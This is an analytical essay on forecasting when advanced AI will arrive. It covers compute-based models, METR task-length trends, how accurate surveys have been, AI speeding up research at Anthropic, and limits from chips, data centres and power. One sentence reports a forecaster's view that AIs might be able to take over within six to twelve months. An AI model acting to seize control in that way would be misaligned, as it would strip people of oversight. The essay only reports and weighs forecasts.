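Kapoor and Narayanan's view suggests forecasting when AI will do particular jobs reliably and how quickly firms will adopt it, rather than forecasting AGI. They expect adoption to take decades, as it did with electricity and computers, so the history of how earlier technologies spread would be more useful to them than trends in computing power.

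Yudkowsky thinks people outside the leading project can rarely predict the timing of a major development more than a year or two ahead. Someone who agrees would distrust any single date, including a distant one, and would prepare without waiting for a clear warning.

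## AI date forecasts built on computing power and measured trends

People were publishing dates for advanced AI long before Yudkowsky questioned whether anyone could predict them. Most based their forecasts on available computing power, measured trends in what AI can do, or researchers' opinions. Between 2020 and late 2026, the dates from all three kinds of forecast moved closer to the present. Most of the short-range predictions we can now score gave dates that were too late, whereas forecasts for EUV lithography tended to be too early.

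### From computing power to a date

A forecaster of this kind first estimates F, the training compute that a stated level of ability would need with today's methods. They then project how much a developer will spend on its largest training run (S), how many operations a dollar will buy (P), and how many times more efficient algorithms will have become (A). The forecast date is the first year in which

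S × P × A ≥ F

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, circulated the best-known forecast of this kind as a draft in 2020. She estimated when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how much computation was needed to train such a system, so she based her estimates on biology. A human brain performs very roughly 10²⁴ operations while growing to adulthood, and she put the total for all of evolution at about 10⁴¹. She gave most weight to figures in between, based on training an artificial network about as powerful as a brain.

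Her other main inputs were:

- Spending of $1 billion on the largest training run in 2025, doubling every two years until it reached about 1% of the largest economy's output.
- A price per operation that halved about every two and a half years.
- Algorithms that halved the computing needed every two to three years.

These gave a median date of about 2050 and a 15% chance by 2036.

At those rates S × P × A doubles about 1.3 times a year, so a tenfold error in F moves the date by about 2.6 years. Her lowest and highest biological estimates of F differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, which moves the date by more than 40 years. The date therefore depended mostly on F, which was the hardest input to check.

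She also underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. In 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, with her other inputs unchanged, a developer would get 100 million times more effective computing in about 11 years instead of 20.

In 2022 Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised the chance of it arriving by 2036 to 35%. One of her reasons was that she now thought a less capable system could be enough, since an AI that could automate AI research might soon produce everything else. Part of the shift therefore reflects a change in the event she was forecasting.

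### Forecasts before and after Cotra's

In 1988 the robotics researcher Hans Moravec estimated that a computer would need about 10 trillion operations a second to match a human brain. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed before 2010 and $1,000 machines to reach it by 2030. Both milestones came early, with supercomputers reaching it soon after 2000 and a $500 games console by 2020. But nobody had human-level AI in 2020, so an accurate hardware forecast had been little help in predicting when the AI would arrive. Moravec's estimate covered the computing needed to run a mind, and Cotra's main advance was to estimate how much is needed to train one.

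| Forecast | Event and date | How it has fared |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | Brain-equivalent hardware for $1,000 by 2030 | About ten years too late |
| Ray Kurzweil, 1999 and 2005 | AI passes a demanding Turing test in 2029; "singularity" in 2045 | Still open; chatbots passed a five-minute version of the test in 2025 |
| Shane Legg, about 2011 | Human-level AI, most likely in 2025, mean 2028 | Most likely year passed without agreement that it had arrived |
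| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI, median about 2050 | Still open; algorithms improved much faster than she assumed |
| Tom Davidson, 2023 | Transformative AI, median about 2040 | Still open; critics found errors in its inputs |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | Transformative AI, with a central estimate in the 2030s | Still open; Epoch has since measured faster progress from 2024 |
| AI Futures Project, April 2025 | AGI, most likely in 2027 | Events ran at 70–90% of the predicted pace to August 2026 |

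Kurzweil's and Legg's forecasts look better now than they did in 2020, when their dates were more than 20 years earlier than Cotra's median. Neither forecaster's method explains the difference, since both extended hardware trends and relied on judgment for the rest.

Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added a feedback loop to Cotra's approach, in which AI that automates part of research speeds up the rest. The AI Futures Project built on this work, and its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* states that correcting some of Davidson's inputs moves the median from about 2040 to about 2030. Epoch AI estimated F from how quickly language models' errors fall as training grows, without using biology.

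The AI Futures Project's own forecast is the easiest to check because it was written as a story with dates. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described one possible future period by period. They considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their medians were later. The project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published that August, graded the scenario and estimated that real progress had been roughly 70–90% as fast as predicted. At 75%, an event that the scenario placed two years after publication would take two years and eight months. The scenario underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was earning around $65 billion. China's government did not consolidate the country's AI projects as predicted, and the scenario was furthest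 off on how prominent AI would be in public opinion.

Kokotajlo's earlier record has the same pattern. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviewed a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the years to 2026. The technical predictions held up, including chatbots that became agents and the size of the largest training run in 2024, but the political and cultural ones mostly did not.

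Two outside critics also found mistakes in the model behind *AI 2027*. After they pointed these out, the median date for a "superhuman coder" with co-author Eli Lifland's settings moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. These changes came from checking the model, with hardly any new evidence about AI. The authors replied that such corrections are normal in a young field and that the alternative is guessing.

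### Extrapolating the length of tasks

A developer can spend more on training without anyone knowing what the resulting model will be able to do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed a more direct measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its staff timed skilled people on a set of software and research tasks, then ran AI models on the same tasks. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that each model attempted each task around eight times and that METR then fitted a curve relating success to the logarithm of the human time. In simplified form it is

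chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is how long the task takes a person and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is 50%, so METR calls h the model's 50% time horizon. It also reports an 80% version, which is shorter. If β is 1, a model that manages four-hour tasks half the time manages one-hour tasks 80% of the time. The human time measures difficulty. It is not how long the AI works.

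OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people about 110 minutes. For the best models, this task length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and METR noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) put the possible faster pace at one doubling every four months.

A forecaster has to choose a rate and a target, then multiply the doubling time by the number of doublings needed. METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time is now about 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is about 22 times as long as o3's 110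 minutes, or roughly four and a half doublings. Starting from o3, the seven-month trend would have predicted this for late 2027, more than a year too late. The four-month trend would have predicted it for about October 2026, within a month or so of the actual date. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between, but the accuracy of the forecast depended mostly on which stretch of past data the forecaster chose.

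In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The time horizons themselves were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large equals about 1.2 doublings, so it would shift forecast dates by only a little over four months at the current rate. METR may also have used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could distort the trend itself.

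Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in time horizons required little improvement in the models, which is a reason to trust the earlier part of the trend less.

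The bigger difficulty is choosing what task length to forecast. The AI Futures Project used task length to forecast an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human programmers than code without AI. By August 2026 it thought this approach had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what task length would be enough. If two forecasters choose task lengths that differ by a factor of 100, their dates differ by two years at the current rate.

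Forecasters may also disagree about whether the time horizon's doubling time will stay constant. Lifland argues that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which constant doubling would never reach, so doublings must eventually speed up. If the next doubling took 3.6 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into 36 months. There is not yet enough past data to tell which pattern is right.

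METR's tasks also favour work that a computer can check. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which works well for code and mathematics but badly for choosing a research direction. For the November update, METR added tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI and that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. A forecaster can reasonably extend the task-length trend to more software work, but it is much weaker evidence about jobs in which nobody can quickly tell whether the work is good.

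### Surveys, platforms and the direction of the errors

In surveys from 2016 and 2022, the typical AI researcher gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by about 2060. A year later, in the 2023 survey, that date was 2047. When researchers were asked about occupations instead of tasks, their date was still much later, 2116.

| Forecaster | Event | Earlier forecast | Later forecast |
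|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Transformative AI | About 2050 (in 2020) | About 2040 (in 2022) |
| AI researchers surveyed | Machines better and cheaper at every task | About 2060 (in 2022) | 2047 (in 2023) |
| Metaculus forecasters | General AI | About 50 years away (in 2020) | 2031 (in late 2024) |
| Demis Hassabis | AGI | 5–10 years away (January 2026) | 2–3 years away (October 2026) |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Late 2029 (January 2026) | Mid-2028 (April 2026) |

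The last row comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Every forecaster in the table moved their forecast to an earlier date, though Kokotajlo had first moved his to a later one after publishing *AI 2027*.

Moving a date earlier doesn't show that the old one was wrong, since none of these events has clearly happened. Narrower predictions are easier to judge. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of them. The clearest failure came from a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers, whose median date for AI solving a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had found a solution to one. Measured against that announcement, the survey's error is about −27 years on a 29-year horizon, nearly as bad as the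 CIA's last forecast of the Soviet bomb. Todd had given a 7% chance of this by December 2027, which on the same basis gives him a Brier score of 0.86, slightly worse than Fermi's for the chain reaction.

Todd had also joined LEAP, a panel that collects forecasts from experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on geopolitical questions. He expected AI models to score 32% on the mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. Models scored 94% by September 2026. Most panellists expected AI to reach an 80% task length of three hours by the end of 2026, and it did in April. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

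Superforecasters and the public did worst in Todd's scoring. AI experts did better but still predicted slower progress than occurred. The heads of AI companies, by contrast, usually predicted advances too early, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. EUV's backers were also too early, but by a larger margin.

His results cover a short period in which progress had sped up, so forecasters who had assumed the older, slower trend were bound to look bad. Most of the questions concern test scores. Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output by now, and they were right. Some AI forecasts have also been too early. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that since about 2024 most people have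 underestimated how fast AI would improve on tasks with clear answers.

### The November 2026 forecasts

In August 2026 Kokotajlo found it striking that three methods of forecasting when the Automated Coder would arrive gave nearly the same answer. The methods were based on task length, company revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. He took their agreement as a reason to be slightly more confident, but his group discarded its forecast dates less than three months later.

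METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, examined performance data for released and unreleased models, and interviewed roughly 15 employees.

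The main number ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and drops to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR could disclose that it had seen supporting evidence, but outsiders can't check it. Access to secret evidence doesn't guarantee a correct judgement, since secret information misled the American officials who forecast the Soviet bomb. But they were assessing a distant rival, while METR at least had evidence from the company it was assessing.

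Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would (close to 2^0.8). This put reality five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, whereas in August they had judged it to be behind. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, the chance of so large an effect by November had been less than 4%.

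They then forecast the date of a "superhuman AI researcher", the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without it.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
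| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained per point on Epoch AI's index of model ability | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Full model, keeping only simulated futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

All the authors concluded that such a researcher will probably arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had given only an even chance of it arriving before 2029, and the rest of the group had expected it later than he did. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

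The six methods agree to within about 18 months, but their agreement is less persuasive than it looks because several of them share evidence. They rely heavily on data from one company over one year, and two use the same staff reports. Agreement between methods had also not kept the August forecast from failing. The February date is the weakest of the six. To get it, the forecasters discarded nearly every future that was likely under their model and kept the few that matched an estimated speed-up of 1.7, which had a very wide range. When they also required the model to match a smaller speed-up in May 2026, the predicted date moved later. A forecaster who trusted the model at all might instead have concluded that the true speed-up was probably somewhat below 1.7.

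### How much AI is speeding up research

The dispute over these dates is largely about how much of Anthropic's progress comes from AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, now at METR but not involved in the assessment, worked backwards to find how much faster researchers would have to be. Her reasoning goes as follows:

1. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute. If compute grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve about two and a half to three times as fast for the total to double. She widens this to two to three times to allow for uncertainty.
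2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use them up, so by now the figure is perhaps ten.

Anthropic's employees told METR that AI made them about 12 times as fast. One forecaster wrote that extending the acceleration points to superintelligence within a year, but she called this a naive extrapolation, and it isn't her median forecast.

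In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) withdraws his earlier endorsement of METR's findings. His best argument, about the second step, is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experiment compute. A company has good reason to give its researchers more compute if they suddenly become more productive. If experiment compute grew at twice its usual rate, it would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24 without any help from AI. He therefore expects this faster growth to explain about as much of the acceleration as AI does.

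He also doubts the staff reports, which came from informal polls on the messaging service Slack. On his assumptions, making each researcher *s* times faster is worth about as much as employing *s*² times as many. A company whose AI made its researchers seven times faster would therefore rather lose 98% of them than give up the AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the typical one would have given up 40% of the team's staff to keep the latest models instead of an older one, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3. This understates AI's total effect because the question compares new AI with older AI rather than with none. But the question is much more careful than asking people for a multiple, and the different baseline can't easily explain the gap between 1.3 and 12.

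Tadepalli's last main objection is that automating AI research is not the same as beating experts at everything. AI might still need data from fields where nobody can check answers quickly. Davidson (2026), who thinks faster research is likely, partly agrees. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson moved strongly towards shorter timelines but only moderately towards an "intelligence explosion", in which automated research keeps accelerating until it produces superintelligence. A doubling of speed rules out the view that a shortage of computing stops AI from helping at all, but not the possibility of a shortage later.

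The evidence on whether AI can choose research well enough is mixed. In August, the AI Futures Project cited early results from a group called P-Zero Research, in which one of Anthropic's models matched human experts at research judgement. But that test used questions with checkable answers, and when models designed tests for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful.

Other forecasters' dates also vary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thought many people had failed to revise their dates earlier in the year. He also reported that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, and that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thought AIs might be able to take over within six to 12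 months. The AI Futures Project is therefore among the earlier forecasters in this group.

Tadepalli's case seems strong enough to make 2027 less likely than the project's headline suggests, but it supports distant dates less strongly. Even if AI explains only half of Anthropic's acceleration, the company's models are still improving faster than the trends most forecasters used in 2024, which were already too slow.

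### What a six-week training delay would change

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by six weeks. A day later Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thought the true figure was slightly higher.

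The estimate is so small because Anthropic's staff can keep improving their algorithms during the delay, so the postponed run starts with better ones. Lifland compared the delay with rules that would keep each new model out of AI research for a while after its creation, assuming the rules applied throughout the period of rapid progress.

| Measure | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that automates nearly all white-collar work |
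|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

A two-week wait slows research more than a six-week training delay because it recurs with every AI model and removes the tool that is speeding up the research. Lifland favours pausing AI research altogether, and so has some reason to find the training delay inadequate, but the comparison follows directly from how the forecasting model works.

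If he is right, the pace now depends more on research than on when any one large training run begins. That would make AI unlike enriched uranium, where six lost weeks at the electromagnetic plant would probably have delayed the first uranium bomb by nearly as long. But the result assumes that researchers can find most improvements without training at full scale. Davidson points out that some algorithms may work only in larger models than anyone has yet trained. To the extent that progress depends on those algorithms, researchers could not make up for a late training run by working on smaller ones, and a six-week delay to the run would set progress back by much closer to six weeks.

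## Forecasting the supply of chips, data centres and power

Whatever algorithms it uses, a company needs chips, data centres and electricity to train and run AI models. Engineers know roughly how long it takes to make the chips, build the data centres and connect them to power, so forecasters can draw up a timeline for this work much as planners did for the uranium plants.

TSMC makes the processors for Nvidia, the dominant seller of AI chips, and packages them with fast memory. Developers build the data centres, and power companies or on-site generators supply the electricity. The first lead time below comes from Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) and the others from Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (August 2024).

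| What must be built or obtained | Typical lead time |
|---|---|
| AI data centre | 12–18 months |
| Gas or solar power plant | Under 2 years |
| Large transformer | Up to 2 years |
| Connection of a new power plant to the US grid | About 5 years in the queue |
| Transmission line | About 10 years |

A developer can therefore finish a building years before the grid can supply it.

### Chips and memory

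In July 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, described the firm's capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to memory, as "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). TSMC had already been expanding this step quickly, with plans to more than double packaging output during 2024 and then increase it by 60% a year through 2026, but demand grew faster. By September its two most advanced chipmaking processes, 3 nm and 2 nm, were also in short supply (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*).

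TSMC expects to invest a record $60–64 billion in 2026 and has nearly 25 building projects under way, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. On its October earnings call, it announced an additional 3 nm factory in Taiwan, with volume production planned for the first half of 2028. It also brought forward its second Arizona factory to the third quarter of 2027. Until these factories open, even a company with unlimited money could get many more of these chips only by outbidding another customer.

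Each AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which comes from a few specialised suppliers. In 2024 Epoch AI reported that these suppliers had nearly sold out until 2026. The leading supplier, SK Hynix, projected that demand would grow by 60% a year, while one analyst firm expected production to grow by 45%. The first figure probably refers to revenue, so the gap between them doesn't prove that a shortage would get worse. But much of the increase in 2024 came from production lines that had been making ordinary memory, and suppliers can convert those lines only once.

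### Power, labour and finance

By April 2026 the operator of the Texas grid was assessing requests to connect more than 410 gigawatts (GW) of large new loads, mostly data centres. The grid's record demand is about 85 GW. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, classify 311 GW of the queue as "phantom" projects that will probably never be built. These requests still take up the operator's time, but a forecaster who treated the whole queue as future demand would greatly overestimate it.

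Many developers avoid the queue by generating power from gas on site, which creates other delays. Oracle told investors in June 2026 that a campus in New Mexico would be ready for its customer in the first half of 2027. Its developers first applied to use gas turbines, which now take several years to get, then switched to fuel cells after having trouble getting pollution permits for the turbines. Fuel cells also need gas, and the planned pipeline had lost its route across state land. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect first power in 2029.

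Published figures on construction labour are scarce, although Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* lists shortages of labour and materials among the threats to schedules. Fitting out the building seems to be the slow part of the work. At a site in New Jersey, the developer DataOne planned to deliver the first 50 megawatts (MW) in four months. It put up the shell very quickly, but installing the cooling and electrical equipment took much longer. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the phase took 10 or 11 months, which they consider very fast by the industry's standards.

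Finance has so far been less of a constraint. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* summarises two findings from the summer of 2026. Investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, so they would increasingly have to borrow or draw on savings. But a case study of Anthropic concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If investors lost confidence, finance could tighten much faster than the other constraints, because lenders can withdraw within a week.

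Wei named chip packaging as the tightest constraint, while Sightline Climate, a data firm that tracks construction projects, blames power, local opposition and shortages of grid equipment. Both can be right because chips limit how much computing capacity the world gains in a year, while power and permits mostly determine which sites get it late. OpenAI, for example, dropped a planned expansion of its site in Abilene, Texas, and moved the capacity to other locations. Chips are therefore probably the tighter constraint on total capacity for now, although no published study ranks all the constraints on one scale.

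### Epoch AI's 2024 study of growth to 2030

In 2024 the computing used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold each year. Epoch AI asked whether this growth could continue to 2030, when the largest run would use about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Epoch AI measured chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, then the standard AI chip.

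The power estimate shows how the calculation worked:

1. Meta had trained its Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 H100s, which needed about 27 MW including cooling and other equipment.
2. A run on trend for 2030 would be 5,000 times larger.
3. More efficient chips would save a factor of four, simpler arithmetic a factor of two, and spreading the work over a longer run a factor of three, or 24 in all.
4. The run would therefore need about 200 times as much power, or roughly 6 GW.

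Epoch AI then estimated how much power one company could obtain. If American data centre capacity grew by 15% a year, it would reach 90 GW by 2030. Other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The best-supplied company might devote about a quarter of that, or 8 GW, to a single training run.

| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest run it would allow (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
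| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips for one run | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (pieces of text or other data) | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays in passing signals between chips | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that the run was probably feasible, and that power would be the first constraint, followed by chips. But the range for power across several sites spans a factor of 100, which is more than three years of growth at the old rate, and its lower end is well short of the target. The study cautiously assumed that power supply would grow no faster than power companies and independent analysts expected. Like the chip industry's roadmaps, it could show that a date was possible but not that companies would meet it, and Epoch AI did not forecast whether anyone would pay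 the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

### How the study compares with what followed

Nobody can score a forecast for 2030 yet, but the trend had held by mid-2025, when the largest known training run used about 4 × 10²⁶ operations. If that figure grew fourfold each year, it would reach 2 × 10²⁹ around the end of 2029.

Chip sales have also grown fast enough. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. By the study's calculation, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents, about as many as the whole world had at the end of 2025. One company may have that many before 2030. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimates that Stargate, seven American sites being built for OpenAI, will exceed 9 GW by 2029, enough for the equivalent of 20 million H100s. That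 date assumes all seven projects go roughly to plan, and only Abilene was operating when Epoch AI published the estimate in April.

The study was less successful at identifying the constraints. It correctly named packaging and memory as the immediate limits on chip production, but described TSMC's output of advanced silicon wafers as unlikely to be the main limit. Its central projection did not include the possibility that AI chips would come to dominate that output. Those wafers are also in short supply in 2026. Power has delayed individual sites but has not yet stopped total capacity from growing.

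Epoch AI reached similar conclusions in later work. With EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, it estimated that the largest training runs of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 GW, a range that includes the earlier figure of 6 GW. Its *AI in 2030* again concluded that growth could continue. It listed shortages of chips or energy, a change in investors' mood, strict regulation and the automation of research as the most credible reasons the trend might break. These studies share a method and many of their sources, so their agreement adds only a little confidence.

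### Announced dates and actual dates

Anyone can check a data centre's progress in satellite images, because large cooling units are hard to hide. Epoch AI combines these images with building permits and company statements to estimate when each building starts operating. It reports *IT power*, the power available to the computers. Total *facility power*, which includes cooling, is typically about 1.3 times as high.

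| Site and event | Announced date | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, first two buildings | First half of 2025 | Operational in September and December 2025 | About +3 and +6 months |
| Abilene, all eight buildings | Mid-2026 | Six delivered by 10 September 2026; the last two probably ready about 1 November | At least +2 months, probably +4 |
| Microsoft's Fairwater, Wisconsin, first building | Early 2026 | 16 April 2026 | About on time |
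| Meta's Prometheus, Ohio, at 1 GW | 2026 | About 0.6 GW at the end of August 2026; 1 GW projected for about April 2027 | About +4 months |

The announced dates come from the builder Crusoe (2025) for Abilene, Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces 'world's most powerful' AI data center* for Fairwater, and ITPro's *Meta working on a 5GW data center to supercharge AI infrastructure* for Prometheus. The outcomes come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* and *Meta Prometheus*. The Prometheus figures have been converted to facility power.

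As with the jet engine, the size of the error depends on which event the forecast meant. Crusoe said the first two buildings would be "energized" by mid-2025, and Oracle began delivering computers that June, so the first building may well have had power on time. The other six had walls and roofs by late July 2026, so a builder could say they were finished about a month late. OpenAI needed working chips, and by that standard the site was probably four months late on a horizon of about 15 months, a relative error of roughly 25%. That is smaller than the median overrun for nuclear reactors. Abilene's eight buildings are nearly identical, and the first took about 16 months from cleared land to operation, so the crews could repeat work they had already done.

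Microsoft was nearly on time with one building, but it had announced three. Epoch AI expects the second in February 2027 and the rest of the campus, which is now much larger, in May 2028. Much of Prometheus was working in 2026, so in that sense it came online that year. But if "1 GW" meant the computers alone, it is projected to reach that figure in July 2028.

The independent trackers were also too optimistic. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast when five sites would pass 1 GW of facility power. The table gives later estimates for four of them, again using the factor of 1.3. The later estimates come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, about a SpaceXAI site in Memphis, and Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*.

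| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Later estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | Between April and mid-June 2026 | Up to +4 months |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 (borderline) | About 0.8 GW in July 2026 | At least +4 months |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | About April 2027 | About +11 months |
| Abilene | July 2026 | About November 2026 | About +4 months |

All four forecasts were too early, although the longest looked only about eight months ahead and construction was already well advanced. Some of the apparent delay may be measurement error. Epoch AI estimates that there is about an 80% chance that an IT power estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and the shortfall at Atlanta is smaller than that factor.

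Satellite images can also mislead because they show a data centre's cooling units but not whether the computers inside are running. In March 2026 Abilene's third and fourth buildings looked complete from above, and in mid-April Epoch AI still counted them as operating. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that on 22 April a post by Oracle implied that only the first two buildings were working. Epoch AI then moved its operating date for the third and fourth to late May, and its date for the last two from July to November.

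### Whether half of all projects are late

Four famous sites might not be typical. E&E News' *Data center construction delays grow* reports that Sightline Climate counted 140 projects that developers planned to finish in 2026, with a total demand of 16 GW, and expected 30% to 50% of them to slip into 2027 or later. Developers had failed to finish 26% of the projects planned for 2025. Axios reported that up to 11 GW of the 2026 capacity showed no sign of construction in February, which was too late for a project that takes at least a year to build to open by December. According to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed*, about a quarter of the nearly 5 GW that the developer QTS had announced since January 2024 was still under construction, despite commitments to open by the end of 2025.

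Knuhtsen and colleagues, who work for the research firm SemiAnalysis, object that Sightline counts announcements from inexperienced developers who often have no customer, financing or equipment. One developer promised 300 MW in 2026 from a planned 5 GW campus, but satellite images show no work at the site. SemiAnalysis never expected such projects to deliver in 2026. Its forecast for the largest companies' own data centres at the end of that year changed by only about 1% over six months.

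The objection to the sample is convincing and explains much of the disagreement. Sightline measures how often announcements come true, while SemiAnalysis forecasts how much capacity will exist. The SemiAnalysis forecast, if accurate, is more useful to a company that wants to know whether the industry will have enough computers. But a forecast that hardly changes may still be wrong. SemiAnalysis also counts it as a success that its end-of-2026 figure for the cloud company CoreWeave matched CoreWeave's own guidance, but it wrote this in June, before anyone could know whether either was correct. The firm sells its forecasts, so it has an interest in showing that free ones are poor.

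### What a national AI project could build

Some people expect governments to override these limits, as the American government did for the atomic bomb. *IV. The Project*, an essay in the *Situational Awareness* series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted that officials in Washington would start to ask for an "AGI Manhattan Project" around 2026 or 2027. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* finds Aschenbrenner's premises about spending and military importance believable but disputes that they must lead to a government takeover. In late 2026 private companies still owned the largest sites.

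*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates what such a project could achieve, without predicting that it will happen. Berg and Ho assumed that the US government would combine the country's private AI computing and spend as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan or Apollo programmes did at their peaks (0.4% and 0.8%, or about $122 billion and $244 billion a year today). They concluded that the project could complete a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, roughly two years ahead of the trend.

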